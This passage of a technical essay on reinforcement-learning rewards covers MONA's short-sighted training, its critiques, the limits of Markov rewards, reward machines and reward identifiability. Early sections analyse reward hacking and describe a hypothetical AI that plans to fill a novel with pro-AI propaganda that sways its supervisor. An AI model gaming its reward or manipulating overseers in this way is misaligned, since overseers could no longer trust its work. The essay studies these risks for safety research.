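A small M keeps the agent close to MONA, while an M that covers the whole task gives ordinary reinforcement learning. This cut-off is sharper than a discount. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 1,000 ten steps away still counts for about 1 now, but with M set to 3 it doesn't count at all.

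Even so, distant rewards can have some influence. A reward beyond the cut-off for the current step will be within the cut-off for a later one, and will affect what the agent learns to do there. That later behaviour can change the rewards that count for the current step. *MONA* says this is probably less dangerous than optimising directly for the distant reward, but that the effects are hard to predict.

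Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for reward hacking. In one small decision problem in the paper, however, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. A short-sighted agent can also hit on a reward hack by accident if the first part of the hack scores well. According to the paper, this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

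### Good ideas that the judge cannot recognise

MONA gives up strategies like AlphaGo's move 37. The 2025 paper did not recommend accepting this loss for the systems of the day. It recommended increasing monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

Byrnes thinks the loss would be far greater than a few missed brilliant ideas. An AI that has spent months designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Because the AI is trying to please the auditor rather than build the aeroplane, the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar. At worst, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

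Judging whether an AI needs more information is a special problem. Suppose the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can check whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training therefore favours requests that seem likely to help the AI, which may not be the ones that would.

One reply is to give the overseer more help. The agent can explain its proposal, although *MONA* warns that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The overseer can also work with AI assistants. In later work, Christiano aims for an overseer made up of a person and many AI copies, who together know more than the single agent they are training. If that works, the agent can surpass any human and still be weaker than its overseer.

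Byrnes's estimate also depends on what future AI is like. He expects systems that learn mostly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and says his conclusions may not apply to language models. In the aeroplane example, a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing will probably propose sensible questions before any audit, which leaves less for the audit to find. But Byrnes's objection is stronger for systems that rely more on their own discoveries.

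### Ngo's critique of myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on approval gives up a lot of capability without a clear gain in safety. If an overseer can't tell whether an email is any good, an ordinary reward lets them give it 0 today and reward the agent next week, when a helpful reply arrives. Training on approval requires them to judge the email now, before they see the reply.

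Ngo also showed that any approval function M(s, a) has an equivalent ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

If the overseer gives 1 to every sensible step and the discount rate is 0.9, adding up the discounted scores gives 3.439 for the four-step route and 4.686 for a six-step detour. Ngo's formula subtracts from each score the part that the next score would count again. Each sensible step before the last therefore earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the last earns 1 because nothing follows it. The four-step route then totals 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 1, and the detour also totals 1.

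Ordinary training on this reward therefore favours the same actions as short-sighted training on the approval. Ngo concludes that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking. An agent may need to plan far ahead to work out which action a far-sighted overseer will prefer. Byrnes similarly worries that an AI that predicts audits well will form expectations about the long-term future, because the auditor does too, and may come to care about that future. Training would not correct this as long as caring about the future also led to good audit scores.

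The equivalence is correct, but the formula can be used only once the approvals are known, so the overseer still has to predict the consequences of each action. Designers who choose an ordinary reward usually measure results instead, and a small measurement error can give a disastrous strategy the highest reward. A small error in approval is more likely to favour a slightly foolish step, because the overseer would still have to approve each step of a disastrous strategy.

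Ngo doubts that overseers would remain so reliable. He imagines an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in the prediction and is swayed by it. A vaguer prediction might avoid this, but it would lack the detail needed to supervise work such as building a rocket, where the choice of a bolt may matter months later.

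This is a serious problem for an overseer who has to predict the agent's exact words, but less so for one who can ask whether a paragraph would help a human novelist finish the book. Asking that question is the most restrictive of the six methods. Safety therefore trades off against ability, and Ngo would rather add some short-sighted supervision to training that mostly looks further ahead. In response to such worries, *MONA* claims only that its method removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks. A model may still pursue them because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

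### An employee with no interest in the results

Byrnes says a MONA agent is much stranger than any human employee, even one who has to get each decision past a careful manager. He compares it to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. The world doesn't end, but the employee believes the same thing about the next email. Real employees, even lazy or dishonest ones, know that somebody may answer the email and that they will have to deal with the answer.

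A possible reply is that organisations already accept this sort of oversight even though it slows them down a lot. They make capable people justify decisions that those people could take faster alone, and research funders choose between proposals years before any results exist. But the researchers also want their experiments to work, and their next grant may depend on it. Human experience therefore supports reviewing plans in advance as one check among several, but it offers little evidence about how well an agent would work if its training reward came only from that review.

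## The case for judging the whole course of events

An overseer who approves one step at a time can miss a fault that no single step contains. For example, whether a delivery keeps a promise depends on what somebody promised earlier, and whose turn it is depends on who went last. A reward for the final result can miss such faults too, because the result may be the same with or without them.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes a supplier with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries, A and B. Under one plan, A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then B gets the same. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the second seems fairer if early access to vaccines protects people's health.

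Suppose instead that every shipment takes 20,000 doses to one country. The supplier can send the shipments in the order A, A, B, B or A, B, A, B. The four shipments and the final state are the same in both cases, and only the order differs.

| After month | Gap between the countries, order A, A, B, B | Gap, order A, B, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
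| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A judge who looks only at the end sees no gap in either case. A judge who adds up the monthly gaps gets 80,000 for the first order and 40,000 for the second. Looking at shipments one by one doesn't reveal the difference, because sending 20,000 doses to A is a problem only if A also got the last shipment. Real programmes face this problem. According to Alamdari and colleagues, COVAX, the international programme for COVID vaccines, aimed for its member countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

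### A task that no reward on single steps can express

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current transition and not on anything earlier. State, action and transition rewards are all Markov. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three notions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
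- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses a ranking if the values or returns are in the required order. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

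One of their examples can be recast as a coffee rota. A robot makes one coffee in the morning and one in the afternoon. It can serve each coffee to Ann or Ben, and each person should get one. The state records only the time of day, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers: a and b for serving Ann and Ben in the morning, and c and d for serving them in the afternoon.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
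|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | yes | a + γd |
| Ben, then Ann | yes | b + γc |
| Ann both times | no | a + γc |
| Ben both times | no | b + γd |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both of the others, their sum would be higher too, so no choice of a, b, c and d works. Each policy here produces exactly one trajectory, so this is a counterexample for all three notions of a task.

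A Markov reward gives "serve Ben in the afternoon" the same score no matter who got coffee in the morning, but taking turns requires a high score if Ann got it and a low score if Ben did. A preference for taking turns also violates temporal γ-indifference, one of the five conditions in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because that condition allows an earlier step to weaken a later preference but never to reverse it.

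Some of the other counterexamples are less troubling. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches, so the two behave identically and no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues treat a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, which rules out cases like this.

### What the algorithms decide

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that take a complete description of a finite environment and a task, and decide whether any Markov reward expresses the task. If one does, the algorithm outputs it. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, the method is as follows:

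1. Calculate how often each relevant policy visits each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values.
3. Require them to beat, by at least some margin ε, every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, using linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form. A suitable reward exists if and only if ε can be positive.

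The third step saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. In the coffee rota, both neighbours of "Ann, then Ben" are unacceptable, and the largest possible ε is 0.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on batches of 200 random tasks in small environments. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the tasks, and the share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random tasks are a poor guide to how often this happens with tasks people want done. The algorithms also require exact knowledge of the environment, and they don't take into account how easily an agent would learn from the reward.

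Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that Markov rewards also can't express most tasks that combine several objectives, or most that depend on an attitude to risk.

A trajectory reward handles the coffee rota easily, by giving 1 if Ann and Ben get one coffee each and 0 otherwise. But it can't express everything. Suppose there is only one coffee, and the fair thing is for the robot to choose at random. The random policy's expected score is the average of the scores for serving Ann and serving Ben, so it can't be higher than both. Fairness here depends on the policy, which you can't tell from a single history. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including scores for whole policies, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that none is both highly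 expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Adding memory to the state

A reward can express the rota if the afternoon state records who had the morning coffee. The reward can then be 1 for serving the other person. For the vaccines, it is enough to record running totals, because the reward can subtract the current gap each month.

It is hard to know what to record. Storing the complete history always works, but 20 coffees can go to Ann and Ben in more than a million orders. A reward that scores each coffee separately needs only 40 numbers. Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Ann's lead over Ben has at most 41 possible values, so storing only the lead is much simpler, but the designer has to realise that the lead is what matters.

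If the task never ends, even the running totals grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes discounting the past as well as the future. If each remembered coffee loses a tenth of its weight at every step, the remembered total can't exceed 10, however long the robot works. But an old injustice also counts for less and less as time passes.

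### Reward machines

A *reward machine* adds memory in a more structured way. It consists of a finite number of stages, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each stage. In the standard example, from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine moves from stage 0 to stage 1 when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in stage 1 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, but stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward.

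Entering the office therefore earns a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without, even if the robot's position and action are the same. The reward is not Markov if the state contains only positions, but adding the stage to the state makes it Markov, so ordinary training algorithms can use it.

Stages also make it easier to assign credit. Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has any coffee. With ordinary training, it would learn only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. Since the machine's rules are known, the algorithm can also calculate what the same step would have earned in stage 1, so the robot learns the way to the office before it needs to go there. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a basic learning algorithm with this technique added still eventually finds the best policy.

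A reward machine has finitely many stages, so it can't count without limit. It can require Ann and Ben to alternate, or allow either of them a lead of up to three coffees, but it can't track a lead that might grow forever.

Somebody also has to supply the stages and a detector for each event. If the detector wrongly reports that the robot has picked up coffee, the machine moves to the wrong stage. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with this kind of noise. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call specifying a machine by hand a daunting task. Their method infers one from recorded states and information about the policy, without rewards or event labels, but they demonstrate it only in gridworlds. *FORM* (2025) warns that learning a reward machine quickly becomes unfeasible as the number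 of stages and events grows.

### People judge clips, but the model adds up steps

Most people who label data for a learned reward already judge a course of events, though a short one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. The reward model scored each step from the current observation and action, added up the scores for each clip and used the two totals to predict the choice.

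This assumes that a person's opinion of a clip is the sum of their opinions of its steps. The model also applies no discount within a clip, which, as Christiano and colleagues note, means treating people as indifferent to when things happen. They knew that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, but their reward model for Atari video games used the last four.

Suppose judges watch recordings of the robot's whole day and always prefer the days when Ann and Ben get one coffee each. Preferring "Ann, then Ben" to "Ann both times" pushes d above c in the fitted reward. Preferring "Ben, then Ann" to "Ben both times" pushes c above d. If each comparison occurs equally often, the best fit sets c equal to d and, for the same reason, a equal to b. The model then gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred, even though the judges always agreed. More data doesn't help, because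 the model can't represent the preference.

For many tasks, adding up rewards for individual steps is good enough. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Showing the judges clips still helped, because matching the results on the robotics tasks with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so there is a trade-off between giving judges more context and giving them more footage to watch.

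The same design is still in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to give reasons for their choices, but its model also combines step scores into a score for the clip. It notes that different sets of step scores can fit the same comparisons.

*SP3O* (2026) trains the policy directly on comparisons of short segments, without a reward model, because hours-long drives are hard to compare. It shows that, under assumptions it calls mild, this pushes the policy in the same direction as comparing full trajectories. Even so, a judge who sees only a short segment can't tell whether the driver kept a promise made before it began.

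### Learning to score a whole history

A reward model can instead learn its own memory. In Early, Bewley and colleagues' *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), the training data consists of complete trajectories with one score each. A neural network reads a trajectory step by step, updates a hidden memory h, and gives each step a reward that depends on it:

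G = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts the reward R and the update rule δ until the totals match the scores. In one task, the agent had to collect a key before entering a treasure zone, but the state recorded only its position. The average squared error in the predicted totals was 7.76 for a model that scored each step independently and 0.39 for the best model that used memory to reward each step.

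The agent needs this memory too. Agents trained on the true reward but without the memory performed poorly, since an agent that has no record of whether it holds the key can't choose its actions accordingly. Early and colleagues therefore pass the model's memory to the agent along with the reward.

Dividing the total between steps is a separate problem. Another of their models was trained only to predict the total, and they used the change in that prediction at each step as the step's reward. On the key task its totals were slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.36, but its error on individual steps was 0.010, compared with 0.001. A model can predict a history's total accurately and still give the agent poor guidance about which steps mattered. All these scores came from a programmed rule, so the experiments don't show that people's judgements have this structure.

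Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human preferences. Their model gives each step a reward that depends on everything before it in the clip, then weights the steps by importance, because people react strongly to remarkable moments. They compared it with a per-step model and with an LSTM, an older kind of network with memory. The table gives average scores for agents trained on each of these rewards and, for comparison, on the true task reward.

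| Tasks | True reward | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Other locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in the maze and small for the robot arm, where the LSTM did worse than the model with no memory. So memory alone doesn't explain the results, and the improvement may come as much from the weights or the type of network. The weights also depend on the complete clip, including what happens later, so they can't guide the agent directly. Kim and colleagues drop them when they train the agent, which therefore maximises something slightly different from the quantity they fitted to people's choices.

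Collecting judgements of long histories remains expensive. *RLAF* (2025) instead uses an automaton, a device much like a reward machine, to compare trajectory segments, and trains a reward model on those comparisons. This requires no human labels, but someone must be able to write the task down as an automaton.

### Language models score the whole response

Reward models for chatbots usually read the prompt and the complete response before giving a score, so they don't have to assume that quality is a sum over steps. If an AI agent deletes a user's files and then asks for permission, a model that reads the whole record can score that agent lower than one that asked first. A process reward model can often do this too, because it normally reads the earlier steps before scoring the current one. In language tasks, the text so far already records those steps, while a robot's designer has to add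 that memory by hand.

Judging the whole course of events works only if the text contains everything that matters. A reward model that sees one conversation can't detect that the agent is breaking a promise from an earlier one. A single score for a long response also doesn't show which steps were good or bad. If an agent deletes something and only then asks for permission, GRPO penalizes the late request as much as the deletion.

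## Which rewards can the data tell apart?

When a single score hides which steps were bad, more data can help, since a step that keeps turning up in bad responses will eventually look bad. But some doubt about the reward remains however much data there is, because different rewards can predict exactly the same judgements or behaviour. A reward is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. It is identifiable "up to" a kind of change if the data would leave only changes of that kind undetermined. What remains undetermined depends on what people judge and on the domain of the reward function that the algorithm fits to their judgements.

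### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known change of this sort in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with 0 for any state that ends the task. Then replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each step, the agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over two steps, this adds

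[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. Each further step cancels another potential, so after n steps the return has changed by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Φ(sₙ) is 0 if the task has ended by then, and γⁿ shrinks towards 0 if the task goes on forever. The return of a complete trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on its starting state. The agent can't choose that state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

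For example, suppose state S leads to M, and M leads to G, where the task ends. Arriving at G gives a reward of 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 at M and 0 everywhere else.

| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Step from S to M | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Step from M to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return from S | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

The shaped reward encodes the same task, although it might appear to punish success because the step that reaches the goal has by far the lower score.

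The shaped reward also leads to the same choices. Suppose the agent can wait at M instead of going on to G. Originally, waiting forever is worth 0 and going on is worth 1. After shaping, each wait earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, for a discounted total of −5 if the agent waits forever, and going on earns −4. Shaping lowers both values by 5, so going on is still better by 1.

Shaping can even turn a reward for results into a reward for progress. Let Φ be the value of each state under the best policy, which is 0.9 for S and 1 for M. Both steps towards the goal then get a reward of 0, and a wait at M gets 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The shaped reward penalizes each step that wastes time, while the original gives a reward only on arrival. Both have the same best policy, so nobody can tell just from watching an agent follow it whether the agent's reward scores results or steps.

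### Grouping the rewards that fit the same data

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f, which takes the true reward and returns the data that a learner would eventually see. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The learner can find the group that contains the true reward but can't tell which reward in it is the true one. A use of the reward is another function g, which might, for example, take a reward and return its best policies. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if g returns the same output for any two rewards in the same group.

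A bathroom scale that rounds to whole kilograms has the same limitation. It can't distinguish 70.1 kg from 70.4 kg, which is fine for most purposes but not for weighing a letter.

The table gives the results for four sources in a fixed environment. "Average" means the average over next states s′. An *impossible* transition is one the environment never produces, and an *unreachable* one never occurs on any trajectory from a start state.

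| What the learner observes | What stays open | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | For some function Ψ, average of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the best actions |
| How often a noisily rational expert takes each action | Successor redistribution and potential shaping | Average of R₂ = average of [R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] |
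| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories from the start | Shaping with equal potential at all start states, and unreachable transitions | R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on reachable transitions, with Φ = k at every start state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | R₂ = R₁ on every possible transition |

When the data consists of best actions, Ψ is the value function of the new reward. The best actions must achieve that value and all others must fall short of it, but how far short doesn't matter. An expert who never makes mistakes therefore gives no information about how bad they would be. The result assumes that the expert takes each action that ties for best at least some of the time. Otherwise a reward of 0 everywhere would fit any behaviour, since all actions would tie.

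A noisily rational expert gives away more, because costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Under Boltzmann rationality,

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [A(s, a) − A(s, b)]

If β is 1 and the expert takes the long route four times as often as the short one, the long route's advantage is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. But this comparison only covers actions within one state. Potential shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s), so the advantages don't change.

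The data can't rule out successor redistribution either, but for a different reason. If a step breaks the vase half the time, a penalty of 2 for a break averages −1, and so does a reward of +8 for a break and −10 otherwise. The expert's Q-values depend only on this average, so the expert behaves identically under both rewards, even though one penalizes breaking the vase and the other rewards it.

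### Why judging pieces reveals more than judging wholes

A judge of fragments can compare a single step with no step at all. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the probability P of preferring the step is 1 / (1 + exp(−βR)), and the learner can solve for the reward:

R = (1/β) log [P / (1 − P)]

With β = 1, judges would prefer the step from S to M over nothing 50% of the time under the original reward, but 98.9% of the time under the shaped one. Comparing fragments therefore easily distinguishes the two rewards, but comparing full trips from S doesn't, because the potential of M cancels within each trip.

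If there are several start states, their potentials have to be equal, because a potential of 5 at one and 0 at another would change the comparisons between trips from different starts.

In practice, judges usually compare two clips of the same length, rather than a step with nothing. Adding a constant to the reward of every step then changes both clips' returns equally, but it can change which route is better. If only arrival counts, the delivery robot's short route has a return of 0.9 and its long route 0.729. With 1 added to the reward of every step, the short route has a return of 2.8 and the long one 4.168. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't show which route the robot should take. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the question of exactly what remains undetermined when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

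The framework also distinguishes precisely between judging actions and judging histories. If an overseer predicts the exact expected return of every action under some policy, which is that policy's Q-function, the predictions determine the reward up to successor redistribution. If a judge instead watches complete trajectories and reports their exact returns, the scores determine the reward up to shaping with a potential of 0 at the start and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. The judge's scores therefore show whether the bad outcome of a risky step is the broken vase or the whole one, which the overseer's prediction for that step does not. However, they don't show how the return divides between the steps, which the overseer's predictions do, at least on average.

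Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources narrows down the reward further than either alone whenever each can detect some change to the reward that the other misses. In this case, the combination determines the reward of every reachable transition. A potential Φ that neither source could detect would have to equal, in each state, γ times its average value in the next state, whatever the action. Since γ is below 1, only Φ = 0 satisfies that.

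The overseer and the judge are idealised. Real people give less precise answers, and whether they are reporting returns at all is a separate dispute.

### Why noise reveals the strength of a preference

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Mistakes are more common when two fragments are close in quality, so their frequency shows how much better one fragment is, while a perfect judge's choices show only which one is better.

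The difference matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the robot can carry the box to the shelf, for a reward of 1, or send it down a chute. Half the time the chute delivers the box early, for a reward of 3, and half the time it loses the box, for 0. The chute averages 1.5, so it is better. If carrying were worth 2 instead, carrying would be better. A perfect judge who compares the three results ranks them the same way in both cases, so the learner can't tell which action is best. A noisy judge with β = 1 prefers the carried box to the lost one 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

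Perfect comparisons can reveal more about the reward in environments with longer fragments. If the discount rate is 0.9 and a judge finds one step exactly as good as two successive steps worth 1 each, the single step must be worth 1.9 (1 + 0.9). Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments the order of fragments determines the reward up to a positive constant factor, but in others it leaves open any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero.

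How much noise helps depends heavily on its assumed form. If judges err 10% of the time, however far apart the options are, the learner can infer only the order of the options from the frequencies. The learner also has to see each pair many times to estimate P. The formula for R contains β, so a learner who doesn't know how noisy the judges are can find the reward only up to scale.

### One free number for every state

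Economists were the first to characterise what a noisy expert's behaviour doesn't reveal about their rewards. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that a person's choices over time determine their rewards only up to a potential. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates their theorem and connects it to machine learning. In the economists' model, the person always picks the best option but has reasons the observer can't see, so the choices look random. In the machine learning model, the agent receives a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang shows that, with suitable scaling, both models give the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices can show which is right.

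Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, used the model with the bonus to write down every action reward that fits a given policy:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(s′)

Here v can be any function of states. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v is the value function for that reward, with the bonus included. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, an action reward consists of 10,000 numbers. The policy provides only 9,000 independent numbers, because the ten probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 1,000 are the values of v, one for each state, which the policy doesn't determine.

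Suppose β is 1 and an expert at the door goes round the hall 80% of the time and through it 20%. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward for going round is log 0.8 = −0.22 and the reward for entering the hall is log 0.2 = −1.61. If v is 2 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, the reward for entering falls to −1.61 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.41. The expert makes the same choices at the door whether it mildly dislikes entering the hall and expects nothing from being there, or strongly dislikes entering but expects something good afterwards.

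One solution is to choose an *anchor action* in each state and fix its reward in advance. Kang cites the economist John Rust's classic study of bus engines, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the model specifies the cost of a new one.

Imagine a manager who decides each month whether to keep or replace an engine. A new engine is worn after a month, and a replacement costs 2 and provides a new engine for the next month. The manager replaces new engines 1% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. For the anchor action,

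V(s) = −2 + 0.9 V(new) − log π(replace | s)

For a new engine, this gives V(new) = −2 + 0.9V(new) + 4.605, so V(new) = 26.05. For a worn engine, it gives V(worn) = 22.14. The reward for keeping an engine is then V(s) + log π(keep | s) − 0.9V(worn), which is 6.12 for a new engine and 1.52 for a worn one. So an observer can work out the monthly benefit of each kind of engine from how often the manager replaces it.

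If the observer had assumed that replacements were free, both estimates would have been 2 higher, and the predicted behaviour would have been the same. Kang therefore calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction. But the assumed replacement cost still sets the level of the estimates. If that assumption is wrong, the method still returns a precise answer, and the observer cannot detect the mistake from the manager's behaviour.

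A deadline can also help, because no future choices remain after the last step before it. An observer who knows what the final states are worth can therefore use the expert's choices on that step to infer the differences in immediate reward between actions. Earlier choices then show how much the expert values being in different states. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time, that every state is reachable in the same number of steps, and that the actions differ enough in where they lead.

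These proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the main result to continuous states and actions, such as the angles of a robot arm, for tasks of a fixed length. Two rewards still produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, ignoring differences in situations that have zero probability.

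They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, such as speed and distance from the goal. If no change in the weights amounts to shaping, unlimited demonstrations determine every weight. The squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, this measure of error excludes differences from the true weights that can't be detected from the data, so a small error doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm has found the true weights.

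### What a narrower domain rules out

If the reward can depend only on the state, or on the state and action, it can't vary with the next state, so successor redistribution is impossible. For the step that breaks the vase half the time, the only action reward with the right average is −1. This restriction rules out the absurd reward of +8 for a break and −10 otherwise, but it also rules out −2 for a break and 0 otherwise, which is what the vase's owner cares about. The −1 reward has the right average only as long as the vase breaks half the time, so it may fail in a new environment. If the true reward is an action reward, however, the Q-function determines it completely, as Skalse and colleagues note.

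Some potential shaping usually remains possible. When each action in a state always leads to the same next state, any potential still produces a valid action reward. In the chain from S to G, each state has only one way out, so even state rewards of 0 and 1 are indistinguishable from 4.5 and −4. In a task that never ends, a constant potential k can still be added in every domain, because it changes the reward at every step by the same amount, (γ − 1)k.

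Shaping with a potential Φ turns one state reward into another only if, in every state, the average of Φ(s′) is the same for all available actions. Cao and colleagues showed that a noisy expert's behaviour identifies a state reward up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones that meet this condition.

The condition is easier to picture when each action has only one possible result. Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A state reward treats those two moves equally, so the expert's preference between them reveals the difference in value between the two states. If chains of links connect all the states, the observer can work out every value up to a constant, and then use the values to work out the reward.

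A robot on a chessboard has to move one square up, down, left or right on every turn. From a white square it can reach only black squares, and from a black square only white ones, so links connect squares of the same colour but never a black square with a white one. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the reward of every white square rises by 0.9 while that of every black square falls by 1. After discounting, a robot that starts on white gains 0.9, loses 0.9, gains 0.729, loses 0.729 and so on, for a total change of 0 on every route. From black, the total change is −1 on every route. The expert's behaviour can't reveal the new rewards, because they change every route from a given square by the same amount.

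Letting the robot stay where it is solves the problem. From a white square it can choose between white and black, which links the two colours. The altered reward would encourage it to sit on white squares, so an observer could tell from the expert's behaviour whether that reward applied. Cao and colleagues show that linking is also the right test when actions have uncertain results, if there are enough actions and their probabilities differ enough.

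Behaviour can sometimes rule out every state reward. For a state reward to fit, their formula would have to give the same R for every action in a state, and often no choice of v achieves this. Suppose an expert can carry the box with one hand or two, with the same result, and uses two hands 80% of the time. No state reward explains that preference. But even if some state reward does fit, the true reward may still be an action reward that differs from it by shaping.

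*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a method by Fu and colleagues, is designed to separate a state reward from the potential during training. It learns a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to become the reward and h to absorb the potential. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, perfect training makes this score equal log π(a | s), which an observer could also get by counting the expert's choices. g is the true reward up to a constant only if the reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, the states are linked, and training reaches its exact optimum.

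### When the ambiguity is harmless

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if a learned reward is used only to find the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that exact returns, noisy comparisons of fragments or full trajectories, and the behaviour of optimal or noisily rational experts each provide enough information to find that policy. Noiseless comparisons do not, as the chute example shows.

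This assumes that training finds a best policy, which practical algorithms can't guarantee. Potential shaping and successor redistribution are still safe if training falls short, because they preserve the ranking of all policies from a given start. Data from a perfect expert is riskier. Suppose the expert always takes the robot round the hall. Penalties of 2 and 0.5 for breaking the vase both fit this behaviour. With the smaller penalty, the short route has a return of 0.4 and the long one 0.729. If the robot fails to learn the long route, its best remaining option is to stay at the door under the larger penalty, but to take the short route and break the vase under the smaller one.

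Shaping is also harmless only for an agent with the discount rate used in the shaping. In the chain with the option to wait, an agent trained only on its next score would go from M to G under the original reward, because moving scores 1 and waiting scores 0. Under the shaped reward it would wait, because waiting scores −0.5 and moving scores −4. Designers who want short-sighted training, as in *MONA*, therefore need a reward whose individual scores favor the right actions, which not every reward in the right group does.

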